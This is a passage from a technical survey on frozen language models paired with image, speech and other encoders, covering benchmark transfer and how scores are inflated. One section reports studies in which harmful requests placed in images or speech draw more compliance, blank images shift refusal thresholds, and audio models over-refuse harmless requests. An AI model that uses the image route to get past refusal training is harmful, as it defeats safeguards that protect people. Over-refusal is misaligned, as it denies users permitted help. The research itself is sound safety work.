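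Facts from text training can remain usable with an image in the prompt, as Frozen's answer about the Wright brothers suggested. LinguDistill adds some evidence from AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. Its distilled student correctly answered 645 questions that the ordinarily tuned model got wrong, and missed 362 that the tuned model got right. The gains came mostly from questions about food webs and biology, which require knowing how things relate as well as reading labels. The teacher had no image training, yet its predictions helped once it could read the student's keys and values. The student was also learning to make those keys and values readable, so the teacher had an easier task than reading the output of a fixed connector.

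The distilled model also learned some errors from the same teacher. Irawan and colleagues examined 172 questions about text in images that only the ordinarily tuned model had answered correctly. The distilled model could still read the text but was worse at copying it exactly. It tended to turn meaningless strings into real words, so that "PEAEC" became "peace". It also rounded numbers, shortened names, and sometimes copied a valid entry from the wrong field of a form. Its score for plain text recognition fell by only 4 points out of 150, but its score for extracting specific information from documents fell by 63.

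This is only indirect evidence about frozen models, since the student was trained. But the habit apparently came from a frozen text model, which has learned that "peace" is far more probable than "PEAEC". When the soft tokens leave some doubt about the letters, the model should produce the more probable text. This fits Shukor and Cord's finding that invented objects are linked to low similarity between image and text vectors, because a model that gets little usable information from an image has to rely more on what usually appears in text.

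None of these experiments compares how well a frozen model reasons about the same problem when it is given as text and as an image. A lower score on the image version wouldn't by itself show worse reasoning, because the model may have misread the problem. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems as text and transcribes 90% of the images correctly. If it fails every problem it misreads, and misreading is unrelated to difficulty, reading errors alone would lower its score to 0.9 × 80% = 72%. If it scored 60% on the images, the remaining 12-point drop could be attributed to weaker reasoning.

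Kielian and colleagues' frozen Gemma model transcribed clean speech accurately, so reading the input need not be what limits performance on such speech. They didn't test whether the model could reason about the content.

### Refusals of requests in images

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and for text models this training uses only text. Refusal tests are closer to a controlled comparison than the experiments above, because researchers can give the same request in different forms.

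*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports such a comparison for three vision-language models that reason before answering, with 100 requests and a safety reminder in the prompt. These are the rates of harmful compliance:

| Model | Request as text (%) | Request in an image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3 | 39.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0 | 21.0 |

Misreading can't explain these increases. A model has to understand a request to comply with it, so reading errors would, if anything, make the gap smaller. But building a reasoning model normally involves training the language model further, so the rates may not apply to frozen models.

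A less alarming result comes from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which tested ten models with images of harmful text and a neutral question. The models refused in 61 to 100% of cases. The paper attributes this to the models reading the words in the image, which activate the safety behavior learned from text.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) supports the idea that text safety training remains available. It used text alone to find refusal directions, which are directions in a model's internal vectors associated with refusing. Strengthening them made three vision-language models refuse more harmful requests with images. The image input may therefore fail to activate the refusal behavior strongly enough, even though the model still has it. The intervention was crude and also made some models refuse more harmless requests.

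### What a blank image does

An image can change refusals even when it has no content. Zhang, Feng and colleagues added a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 vision-language models, five of them with their reasoning mode both on and off, which makes 22 settings. To separate general caution from the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, they computed a refusal threshold

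c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher c means fewer refusals overall. When the requests were given as text, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful ones and 20.9% of the harmless ones, so c was about 0.25. With the blank image, the rates fell to 29.3% and 4.8%, and c rose to 1.10.

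The threshold changed clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and more permissive in seven. Ordinary photographs usually had about the same effect as the blank image. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a fair comparison, so a longer prompt usually doesn't explain it.

The team also tested whether the image affects refusals through attention. In most settings the image came after the request, so the request's vectors couldn't change, but refusals changed anyway. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 46 of 100 harmless requests as text and 82 with the image. When the researchers stopped later positions from attending to the image, it refused 55. They also measured the average change the image made to the vector at the last position before the answer. Adding this change to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65, while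 adding a random vector of the same size had no clear effect.

These models weren't selected for having frozen language models, but the route is the same whether or not the language model's weights were trained. The direction of the change does seem to depend on training. Of two versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the same architecture, one became stricter and the other more permissive. Training a connector only to describe images does nothing to keep the threshold where text training put it.

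Zhang, Feng and colleagues say their results refute the conclusion of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusals depend mainly on the text rather than the image. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because that study used clearly harmful requests, and five of its ten models refused more than 90% of them whatever the image. At rates that high, the same shift in z has less effect. Lowering z by 0.5 reduces a refusal rate of 97% to about 92%, but a rate of 60% to about 40%. The text probably does decide the outcome when a request is clearly harmful, but an image can change it when the model might either refuse or comply.

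### Refusals of spoken requests

At least one paper has measured refusals in an audio system with a frozen language model. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) played 588 harmful requests, read by a speech synthesizer, to several systems. DeSTA2.5, which has a frozen Llama 3.1 and a Q-Former for audio, refused 87%. Among the others, Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the requests, Ultravox refused 83%, Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68%, Voxtral refused 60%, and LLaMA-Omni refused almost none.

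The DeSTA2.5 result shows that a frozen model's safety training can take effect with speech, but not that soft tokens alone are enough to trigger it. The system also runs a speech recognizer and gives the language model a written transcript, so the model receives the harmful words as ordinary text. Foo and Lee don't report how often these systems refuse the same requests in writing, so the loss from using speech is unknown.

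They then looked for where in each system refusals depend on the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They removed this difference from the internal vectors at one place at a time and measured the change in the model's preference, at the first word of its answer, for openings like "I'm sorry" over openings like "Sure". In DeSTA2.5, removing it at the Q-Former's output changed the preference by −0.07, and removing it in layer 20 of the language model changed it by −6.03. The other systems showed the same contrast. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing a difference measured with text had 99% of the effect of removing one measured with audio.

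The refusals seem to depend on the language model's own layers, as one would expect if the text training carries over. However, only the harmless requests followed templates, and with more natural harmless requests the effect in Qwen2.5-Omni shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. In DeSTA2.5, none of the refusals became harmful answers after the change, so the first-word measure doesn't capture everything that produces a refusal.

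Spoken requests draw more toxic answers than written ones from some models, and less toxic answers from others. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared answers to the same prompts in both forms and found fairly small differences in toxicity. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to audio, and Qwen2 to text.

Audio models can also refuse too often. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests them with spoken requests that sound harmful but aren't, some of which make sense only in light of background sounds. Several models refused less often when the researchers also described the background in writing. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models make too little use of the audio when deciding whether to refuse.

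## Tests of transfer across image tasks with one model

One frozen language model with one connector can caption photographs, answer questions about them and handle many datasets it was not trained on, all by generating text. In 2022 and 2023, such systems sometimes beat specialized ones, mostly on tasks where the specialized ones had little training data. Text output was poorly suited to searching a collection of images, sorting pictures into a thousand classes or outlining an object. For those tasks, developers usually retrained the connector or added a task-specific head.

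### Four grades of transfer

Papers use "zero-shot" for several different tests, so it helps to grade a result by how far the test is from the training:

1. New dataset: the system trained on this kind of task, such as captioning, but with other data.
2. New task type: the system never trained on this kind of task and gets only a question or instruction.
3. New task from examples: the prompt also contains a few worked examples, and no weights change.
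4. New task after retraining: the language model stays frozen, but developers train the connector again for each task.

Retraining gives each task its own connector, so success doesn't show that one system can cover many tasks. For most of its results, *eP-ALM* trained new linear layers and soft tokens on each benchmark's training data. Such retraining can take little data, since the system reached about 80% of its full performance with 1% of the training examples.

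*LeVLJEPA* (2026) also retrained the connector, using a new MLP for each of three question sets, to compare image encoders paired with frozen language models. SigLIP was the best of the three encoders at zero-shot classification but the worst when paired with a language model. Three encoders are too few to establish a rule, but an encoder's classification score appears to be a poor guide to how well it will work with a language model.

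A connector can fail on a new dataset even when the task is the same. The linear version of X-InstructBLIP, for example, captioned COCO images well but Flickr30k images very badly.

### BLIP-2 with different language models

BLIP-2's connector was trained only on captions, so answering questions about images was a new task for it. On VQAv2, Li and colleagues reported 65.0% without examples, compared with 56.3% for the 80-billion-parameter Flamingo, which has 54 times as many trained weights. On OKVQA, which needs outside knowledge, Flamingo scored higher, with 50.6% to BLIP-2's 45.9%. The table shows BLIP-2's accuracy with different language models, each paired with the larger of its two image encoders.

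| Language model | VQAv2 (%) | OKVQA (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 52.3 | 31.7 | 34.6 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 52.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| FlanT5-XL, 3 billion | 63.0 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| FlanT5-XXL, 11 billion | 65.0 | 45.9 | 44.7 |

Li and colleagues suggest that Flamingo won on OKVQA because its 70-billion-parameter language model knows more than FlanT5-XXL. The table gives this some support. Within each family, the larger model scored about 5 points higher than the smaller one on OKVQA but at most 2 points higher on the other two sets, so size seems to matter most when the answer isn't in the picture.

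Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. The smallest Flamingo scored 41.2% on OKVQA with a language model of only 1.4 billion parameters, slightly more than BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL and almost 5 points more than BLIP-2 with the larger OPT. One possible reason is that Flamingo's zero-shot prompts contained two worked examples from the task with the images removed, which could show the model what a good answer looks like. The *Flamingo* paper reports that using only one text example made results much worse, because the model then produced text too similar to it.

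The gap between OPT and FlanT5 also seems to be largely about answering questions in the expected way, since FlanT5 had learned to follow instructions and OPT hadn't. The gap disappeared when Li and colleagues retrained the Q-Former and the image encoder on VQAv2 questions, with the language model still frozen. OPT with 6.7 billion parameters then reached 82.2% and FlanT5-XL 81.6%. For both language models, the retraining also used higher-resolution images and gave the question to the Q-Former. OPT could therefore make good use of visual information once the connector had learned to get short answers from it.

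### Flamingo on 16 benchmarks

The Flamingo paper tested one set of weights on 16 image and video benchmarks. With 32 examples in the prompt, the largest model beat the best fine-tuned system on six of the benchmarks. The table below lists those six, then four of the others. Scores are accuracies or similar measures, except in the captioning rows, which use CIDEr, and the hateful memes row, which is explained below.

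| Benchmark | Flamingo, no examples | Flamingo, 32 examples | Best fine-tuned system | Examples used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 50.6 | 57.8 | 54.4 | 10,000 |
| Video questions (MSVD-QA) | 35.6 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 27,000 |
| Captions (Flickr30k) | 67.2 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 30,000 |
| Video questions (iVQA) | 40.7 | 45.3 | 35.4 | 6,000 |
| Video questions (STAR) | 39.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 46,000 |
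| Video questions (NextQA) | 26.7 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 38,000 |
| VQAv2 | 56.3 | 67.6 | 80.2 | 444,000 |
| Captions (COCO) | 84.3 | 113.8 | 143.3 | 500,000 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 35.0 | 37.9 | 54.7 | 20,000 |
| Hateful memes | 46.4 | 70.0 | 79.1 | 9,000 |

On all six benchmarks where Flamingo won, the specialized system had fewer than 50,000 training examples. Flamingo lost on all five where its rival had more than 100,000. On iVQA, STAR and NextQA, it was already ahead without the 32 examples in its prompt. The wins therefore reflect the specialized systems' lack of training data as much as Flamingo's ability to learn from a prompt.

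However, Flamingo lost clearly on TextVQA despite that task's small training set, and examples in the prompt hardly helped. The 64 visual vectors may fail to convey small print, which the examples can't supply, but Flamingo's paper doesn't test this explanation.

To guard against a common source of bias, the team used only five of the benchmarks to make design decisions and held out the other eleven. Four of the six wins were on the held-out benchmarks.

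### InstructBLIP's held-out datasets

While Flamingo learned from web data alone, Dai and colleagues trained InstructBLIP's Q-Former on a range of annotated tasks and tested how well it transferred to others. They collected 26 datasets in 11 categories, trained on 13 and held out the other 13, including all the datasets in four categories: visual reasoning, questions about video, dialogue about an image, and image classification. For each task they wrote 10 to 15 differently worded instructions.

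The table compares InstructBLIP with BLIP-2, which had trained only on captions.

| Held-out dataset | Grade | FlanT5-XXL: BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | Vicuna-13B: BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCaps (captions) | new dataset | 98.4 | 120.0 | 103.9 | 121.9 |
| ScienceQA | new dataset | 64.5 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| VizWiz | new dataset | 29.4 | 30.9 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| TextVQA | new dataset | 44.1 | 46.6 | 42.5 | 50.7 |
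| GQA | new task type | 44.6 | 47.9 | 41.0 | 49.5 |
| IconQA | new task type | 45.4 | 51.2 | 40.6 | 44.8 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | new task type | 68.2 | 65.6 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Visual Dialog | new task type | 46.9 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| MSVD-QA (video) | new task type | 34.4 | 44.3 | 20.3 | 41.2 |
| iVQA (video) | new task type | 45.8 | 53.8 | 23.5 | 51.0 |

Training on instructions helped almost everywhere, and the gains on new task types weren't clearly smaller than those on new datasets. But the held-out categories are fairly close to the training tasks. GQA, like the training dataset VQAv2, consists of questions about photographs. Video questions differ from image questions mainly because they come with four pictures. None of the held-out tasks requires a new kind of output, such as coordinates.

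The exception was VSR, in which the system judges whether a statement about the position of objects is true. With FlanT5-XXL the score fell by 2.6 points, and with Vicuna-13B it stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is consistent with learned queries conveying positions poorly, though the much better result with FlanT5 means that the language model matters too.

On video questions, BLIP-2 did far worse with Vicuna than with FlanT5, while InstructBLIP did nearly as well with Vicuna as with FlanT5. As with OPT, the connector seems to have learned to get usable answers from a language model that previously did badly on this task.

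To test whether the instructions helped or just the extra data, Dai and colleagues retrained the system on the same datasets without instructions, and again with only a short label naming the task and dataset. All three versions did about equally well on new examples from the training datasets, but only the version trained with instructions improved on BLIP-2 on held-out datasets. Varied wording probably kept the connector from tying its soft tokens to a few fixed prompts, the failure that Zhai and colleagues saw when they trained LLaVA's connector on a single dataset. The test puts the version trained without instructions or labels at a slight disadvantage, because it saw instructions only at test time. Dai and colleagues tested the version trained with labels both with instructions and with labels.

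The mix of datasets mattered less. Dai and colleagues sampled each dataset in proportion to the square root of its size, so a set with a hundred times as many examples came up ten times as often. They also adjusted a few weights by hand. Without this balancing, held-out scores with FlanT5-XL fell by 0.1 to 4.4 points.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Li and colleagues gave BLIP-2 example questions about images, with answers, and saw no improvement. They attribute this to the training data, in which every sample had one image and one caption, so the system never had to relate several pairs. They cite Flamingo for the same observation. When the Flamingo team removed web pages that mix images and text from the training data, their smallest model's overall score with four examples fell from 70.7 to 53.4.

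Most of that fall came from captions. The COCO score dropped from 86.5 to 54.1 and the video caption score from 53.4 to 23.5, while VQAv2 accuracy dropped only from 55.8% to 52.7%. The finished model scored 73.0 on COCO with no captioned images in the prompt. It had trained for longer than the model that scored 54.1, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but putting several images in the prompt may have lowered the score of a model trained on only one image at a time. The team ran this test only with four examples in the prompt, so it doesn't separate the ability to learn from examples from the general benefit of the web pages, which was also large in VILA's experiments.

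Frozen contradicts the strongest version of Li and colleagues' explanation, because it trained on single pairs and four examples still raised its VQAv2 accuracy by 8.7 points. However, its blind version gained 7.1 points, so most of the benefit came from the text of the examples. BLIP-2 had less to gain from such text because its prompt for FlanT5 already asked for a "short answer" and the team set decoding to favor short ones.

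Joining separate captioned images into one training sequence is also an easy substitute for using web pages. In *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*, Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023) did this half of the time when connecting CLIP to a frozen OPT model with the three million Conceptual Captions pairs. They found that it helped the model attend to the right image.

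FROMAGe was tested on stories told in five captioned pictures, where it had to find the last picture of each story in a large collection. It ranked the right picture first in 13.2% of cases when given all five captions, and in 18.2% when also given the four earlier pictures. CLIP scored 8.8% with the captions alone and 2.4% when the pictures were averaged in. This shows that a frozen language model can use several images as context, which isn't quite the same as learning a task from examples. A writing experiment is a better test of learning from examples. Given only the last picture, FROMAGe wrote a plain caption, but given the rest of the story as well, it continued in the style of a story, and human raters found the result more coherent.

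Koh and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model for comparison. Accuracy at choosing the right reply in a dialogue about an image fell from 14.6% to 1.0%, the same as guessing among the 100 candidates.

### Where one set of weights was not enough

BLIP-2 used three different sets of weights to produce its scores for question answering, captioning and retrieval, although the paper's overview of results lists them in one row, under "zero-shot" and with 188 million trainable parameters. Only the question-answering score came from the system as first trained.

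For captioning, Li and colleagues retrained the Q-Former and the image encoder on COCO, about 1.1 billion parameters in total. The score of 121.6 on NoCaps therefore measures transfer to a new dataset after training for the task. For retrieval, they removed the language model and trained the stage-one Q-Former further on COCO, together with the image encoder. They used it to select 128 candidates by similarity, then reranked them by matching score. On Flickr30k, the right caption ranked first for 97.6% of images, and the right image ranked first for 89.7% of captions.

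Retraining also helped InstructBLIP. When Dai and colleagues trained the Q-Former of the FlanT5-XXL version on ScienceQA, accuracy on that dataset rose from 70.6% to 90.7%. The same training starting from BLIP-2 gave 89.5%, so InstructBLIP's broad instruction training added little once the model was trained on the task itself.

Retrieval can be done with the language model left in place. FROMAGe adds one new token at the end of a caption and trains a linear map from the model's final vector at that position to a vector for image search. It was slightly worse than CLIP with a single caption (11.3% against 11.9%) and better only with longer text. SLQ does something similar with a frozen multimodal model and 20 trained queries. Both search with vectors rather than generated text, so each needed a newly trained output.

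Flamingo can classify images by producing the class name as text, but it was not very good at this. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the largest model reached 66.4% with 16 randomly chosen examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose to 77.3% when the team used the image encoder to find the most similar pictures among 5,000 labeled ones, put those in the prompt, and averaged over several orderings. The encoder alone, matching images with class names and using no examples, scored 77.9%. On a video set with 700 kinds of action, Flamingo with the same method was slightly ahead of its encoder (64.2 against 62.9) but behind CLIP, which scored 69.6. The team points out that contrastive training directly optimizes the matching of images with text, and that classification is a special case of such matching.

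### Masks and locations

A language model can give an object's position by writing four coordinates, and Wang and colleagues tested IAA on this task with Llama 3 frozen. An exact outline, or mask, is much harder to write as text. The usual solution is to add a special output token and a segmentation head, and fine-tune the language model along with them.

That fine-tuning often damages everything else. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *F-LMM*, tested several systems of this type and proposed an alternative that leaves the whole vision-language model frozen. When such a model writes "two elephants", its attention weights at those words already indicate roughly where the elephants are. F-LMM works as follows:

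1. It collects the attention from the chosen words to every image position, in all layers and heads, and averages over the words.
2. It treats the results as a stack of small pictures and passes them to a small convolutional network, which predicts a rough mask.
3. A second module, adapted from the segmentation model SAM, sharpens the mask using SAM's own image features and the words' internal vectors.

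Wu and colleagues trained the new modules on about 190,000 samples, which took 20 hours on eight GPUs. In the table, MMBench and MM-Vet test question answering. The RefCOCO columns show how well the predicted mask for a described object overlaps the true one.

| System | MMBench | MM-Vet | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, fine-tuned | 0.4 | 19.1 | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| GSVA, fine-tuned | 17.8 | 19.4 | 77.7 | 68.2 |
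| GLaMM, fine-tuned | 36.8 | 10.3 | 78.6 | 70.5 |
| F-LMM on LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 30.5 | 75.2 | 63.7 |
| F-LMM on DeepSeek-VL | 73.2 | 41.5 | 76.1 | 66.4 |

F-LMM's masks are slightly worse than the best fine-tuned ones, and its question answering is unchanged. LISA scores 0.4 on MMBench, which requires a single letter as the answer. Random letters would score higher, so LISA must have stopped answering in that form, and its low score doesn't mean that it understood almost nothing. On MM-Vet, which accepts free text, the gap is smaller but still large.

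The frozen model's attention supplies the location, and SAM supplies much of the outline. Without the SAM module, the smallest model's score on a test of drawing masks for phrases fell from 64.9 to 50.8. F-LMM was also better than LISA at finding an object from an indirect description that requires reasoning (46.2 against 36.8), although it wasn't trained on such descriptions. Locating the relevant region first and then zooming in raised its score on questions about documents from 43.2 to 53.8.

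*PixFoundation* (Siam, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuned segmentation systems. It took questions from two existing benchmarks and added a mask of the object that each question asks about. Most of the systems had become worse at answering questions, and some were worse at finding objects than models that had never been trained on masks. The paper also found that attention can fall on the right object at a word for its location or appearance rather than at its name. F-LMM reads attention only at the name, so it may miss this.

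Other researchers have worked without a trained head. *Emergent Visual Grounding in Large Multimodal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (2024) takes the image position with the highest attention and gives it to an unmodified SAM as a starting point. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) needs no training. It selects the attention heads that track objects best, and reports that three out of thousands were enough. This method came close to F-LMM with models of about 7 billion parameters, but F-LMM was better with smaller ones. Finer targets still seem to need trained components. *Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs* (2026) adds a trained module to a frozen model to point at parts of objects, such as the handle of a knife.

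All of these methods start from already trained vision-language models, and in many of them, including LLaVA-1.5, the language model had been trained on images. It is uncertain whether attention is as informative in a language model that has stayed frozen since its text training.

### How guessing, format and overlap inflate scores

Suppose a system knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, and that guessing succeeds with probability g. Its score is then

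s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g)

On VSR, where g is 50%, InstructBLIP scores 65.6% with FlanT5-XXL, which gives a k of 31%, and 52.1% with Vicuna-13B, which gives a k of only 4%. The hateful memes benchmark measures how often a system rates a hateful meme above a harmless one, so chance again gives 50. Flamingo scores 46.4 without examples, which is below chance, and InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XXL scores 54.1, which is slightly above it.

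For open questions, g is the score of a blind baseline. Frozen scores 29.5% on VQAv2 and its blind baseline scores 26.2%, so k is about 4%. Li and colleagues don't report a blind baseline for BLIP-2. If FlanT5-XXL could guess 40% of the answers without the image, BLIP-2's 65.0% would give a k of 42%. BLIP-2's lead over Flamingo on VQAv2 could also come partly from a language model that guesses short answers well.

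The way a test is run can raise or lower a score without any change in what the system understands. On seven datasets, including ScienceQA and two of the video sets, Dai and colleagues had InstructBLIP choose the most probable answer from a list of candidates, which is easier than writing the answer freely. On TextVQA, InstructBLIP scored 46.6% and Flamingo 35.0%, but the comparison isn't fair because InstructBLIP received the output of a text-recognition program, while Flamingo had to read the text itself. eP-ALM was at a disadvantage because its team counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

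Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect results. Siam shows examples in which rephrasing a request, or adding a slight grammatical mistake, made Qwen2.5-VL locate the wrong region. A benchmark with one fixed prompt won't measure this sensitivity.

Overlap with training data is harder to measure. BLIP-2 was trained on captions from COCO and Visual Genome, which also supplied the photographs for VQAv2, OKVQA and GQA. The test images may not be the same ones, but they are of the same kind, so these tests are closer to BLIP-2's training data than "zero-shot" suggests. The Flamingo team removed near-copies of COCO, VQAv2 and OKVQA images from its captioned pictures. It didn't filter its web pages, but a check of their 185 million images found only 125 exact copies of test or validation images from six benchmarks.

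Dai and colleagues made sure that no test data appeared in InstructBLIP's training sets, but related data did. TextCaps, one of the training sets, uses the same collection of photographs as the held-out dataset TextVQA.

### Frozen backbones on current benchmarks

Recent tests of strictly frozen text models on new benchmarks are rare. The most informative is *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which reports training a module of about 50 million parameters for frozen text-only models of various sizes. With a 743-billion-parameter language model, the system scored 71.4% on MMMU's college-level questions and 56.8% on MMMU-Pro. A second, unrelated frontier model gave nearly the same results. IAA, with its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, had scored 39.0% on MMMU.

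MMMU-Pro is a better test than MMMU of how much the system gets from the image. It leaves out questions that text-only models could answer and adds more wrong choices, so background knowledge and guessing help less. A model with 743 billion parameters could probably answer a fair number of the original MMMU questions without the image.

In the same experiments, the ability to perceive single images stopped improving at a fairly small model size. The larger language models presumably do better on hard questions because of knowledge and reasoning they learned from text, which is the kind of transfer that freezing is meant to preserve.

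The training data contained no tasks that required comparing images, and the ability didn't emerge at any model size. A frozen language model can contribute what it learned from text, but a larger one didn't make up for this gap in the connector's training. The result supports Li and colleagues' explanation for BLIP-2's failure to learn from examples, since learning from examples also requires relating several images.

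## Trials with speech, time series, molecules and other inputs

Frozen language models seem most useful for new kinds of input that contain words. With speech, a frozen model can translate or answer questions even if its connector wasn't trained on either task, as long as training doesn't make the soft tokens act as an instruction to transcribe. With time series such as electricity use, researchers disagree about whether the language model helps, and removing it often improves forecasts slightly. A frozen pretrained model nearly always beats a frozen model with random weights, but in some tests a system with no language model beats both.

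### GPT-2 on digits, lists and proteins

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* tested whether a text model's layers can process sequences unrelated to language. The researchers froze the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. They trained a linear input layer, a linear output head, the vectors that mark each position, and the scales and offsets of layer normalization. For small photographs, these trained parts made up about 0.09% of the weights. Information could move between positions only through the frozen attention layers.

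This mostly frozen model did about as well as fully trained transformers. Its accuracy was 12.7% at predicting which of 1,195 folds a protein has, compared with 9% for a trained transformer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 72.1%, versus 70.3%. However, the frozen model used for CIFAR-10 had 36 layers and the trained one had only three, because larger trained models were unstable.

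Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates. The original team had used 10⁻³ for nearly everything, which is just below the rate at which the unfrozen models' accuracy collapses. Rothermel and colleagues also repaired the data for ListOps, which asks for the result of nested operations on digits. The old code had cut off long problems and dropped the closing brackets, so many were impossible to solve. These are the accuracies in percent with the best learning rate for each version:

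| GPT-2 | ListOps | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Trained from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Trained from pretrained weights | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

In tests by Rothermel and colleagues, which left out the protein task, training the whole model gave better results than freezing it on every task, even when training started from random weights. The apparent advantage of freezing therefore came from the learning rate. Pretraining on text still helped the frozen model, but sometimes much less than in the original paper. On handwritten digits, the frozen model with pretrained weights beat the one with random weights by 6.3 points in the original paper and by 0.5 points in the new tests.

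The original paper also has evidence that the benefit needn't come from language. A model pretrained only to recall strings of bits reached 97.8% on the digits when frozen, close to the text model's 98.0%, but on proteins it scored 7.8%, below the 9.3% for random weights. All of these systems used a trained output head, so the tests measure whether frozen layers can process unfamiliar sequences but not whether knowledge from text carries over.

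### SALMONN and overfitting to trained tasks

Speech trials test that knowledge more directly, because the system answers in words. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) connects two audio encoders to the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. One encoder comes from the speech recognizer Whisper, and the other, BEATs, handles sounds such as barking or music. Each returns 50 vectors per second, and the team joined the two vectors for each moment.

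SALMONN cuts the sequence into windows of 17 vectors, about a third of a second each, and runs a Q-Former with a single learned query on each window instead of compressing the whole recording at once. A 30-second recording gives 88 soft tokens in chronological order, so a token's position indicates its time in the recording. This avoids the problem that image Q-Formers have with position.

Unlike X-InstructBLIP, SALMONN adds LoRA to the language model. It multiplies the LoRA update by a factor s, which is 4 during training. The Q-Former and LoRA together have about 33 million trainable parameters. Tang and colleagues trained them on transcription and audio captioning, then on 12 tasks with instructions.

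The system did well on those tasks but often treated a new instruction as if it were a trained one. Asked to write a story based on a recording, it never did so. Tang and colleagues call this task over-fitting and explain it with Bayes' rule. For a recording X, an instruction I and a response Y,

P(Y | X, I) = P(Y | X) P(I | Y, X) / P(I | X)

P(Y | X) is the probability of the response when the instruction is unknown. Training on so many transcripts and captions makes this probability very high for responses of that kind, and a new instruction can't outweigh it. Measurements support this explanation, since the system gave a higher probability to a caption than to a story even when the instruction asked for a story.

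Lowering s to about 2 after training let the system write stories and answer spoken questions, but made it worse at the tasks it was trained on. Tang and colleagues therefore had the system with the lower s write 12 stories about recordings, then trained SALMONN on these stories for only 12 steps. The table shows results on untrained tasks before and after this extra training. The last column shows results for Vicuna when given a transcript from Whisper.

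| Task | Instructions followed (%) | Accuracy (%) | Vicuna with transcript (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken questions | 29 → 98 | 19 → 41 | 77 |
| Extracting details from commands | 77 → 99 | 33 → 41 | 46 |
| Stories | 0 → 100 | – | – |
| Questions about background sounds | 4 → 73 | 2 → 50 | – |

So the frozen model's abilities had been available all along, though the repaired system still did much worse on spoken questions than Vicuna did with a transcript. The repair also lowered one measure of audio captions from 47.6 to 40.3.

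Even before the repair, SALMONN could translate English speech into German, a task it had not been trained on. It scored 19.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, while Vicuna scored 16.5 when given a transcript. Training on translation into Chinese probably made the German task easier for SALMONN.

The overfitting seems to be mostly in the LoRA weights, since training LoRA alone on the 12 stories worked almost as well. A strictly frozen language model might therefore avoid the problem.

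### Strictly frozen models and new spoken instructions

It doesn't. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AzeroS*, trained only an MLP connector of 23.8 million parameters between a frozen speech encoder and a frozen Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of training target on VoiceBench, a set of spoken requests that test knowledge, reasoning and safety:

| Training target | VoiceBench, overall | Harmful requests refused (%) |
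|---|---|---|
| The transcript, after an instruction to transcribe | 22.26 | 3.46 |
| Qwen's own reply to the transcript and an instruction to transcribe | 57.89 | 95.96 |
| Qwen's own reply to the transcript, with no instruction | 68.70 | 98.27 |

When trained to produce transcripts, the connector overfitted while the language model stayed unchanged, much as LLaVA's connector did in Zhai and colleagues' experiments. The refusal rate of 3.46% probably doesn't mean that the system complied with the other requests, because a harmful request that is only transcribed also counts as not refused.

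In the best version, Qwen first generates its normal reply to a transcript, such as "what shall we do if they suddenly walk in on us". The connector then learns to produce soft tokens that lead the same frozen model to the same reply. The replies vary so much that the connector can't lower the loss by always pushing the model toward one kind of output.

After training on more data, the finished system scored 73.13. Qwen2.5 scored 77.52 when it read the same requests with special punctuation removed, and 82.69 with the punctuation left in. This comes close to testing one frozen model on the same problems in two forms, which the image studies did not do. Removing the punctuation lowered the score by about five points, and using the connector lowered it by about four more. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the scores were 72.1 for speech and 74.1 for unpunctuated text. On reasoning problems both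 scores were 56.3, compared with 80.0 for punctuated text. But the transcription-trained version had scored 47.8 on those problems, so 56.3 may be close to guessing.

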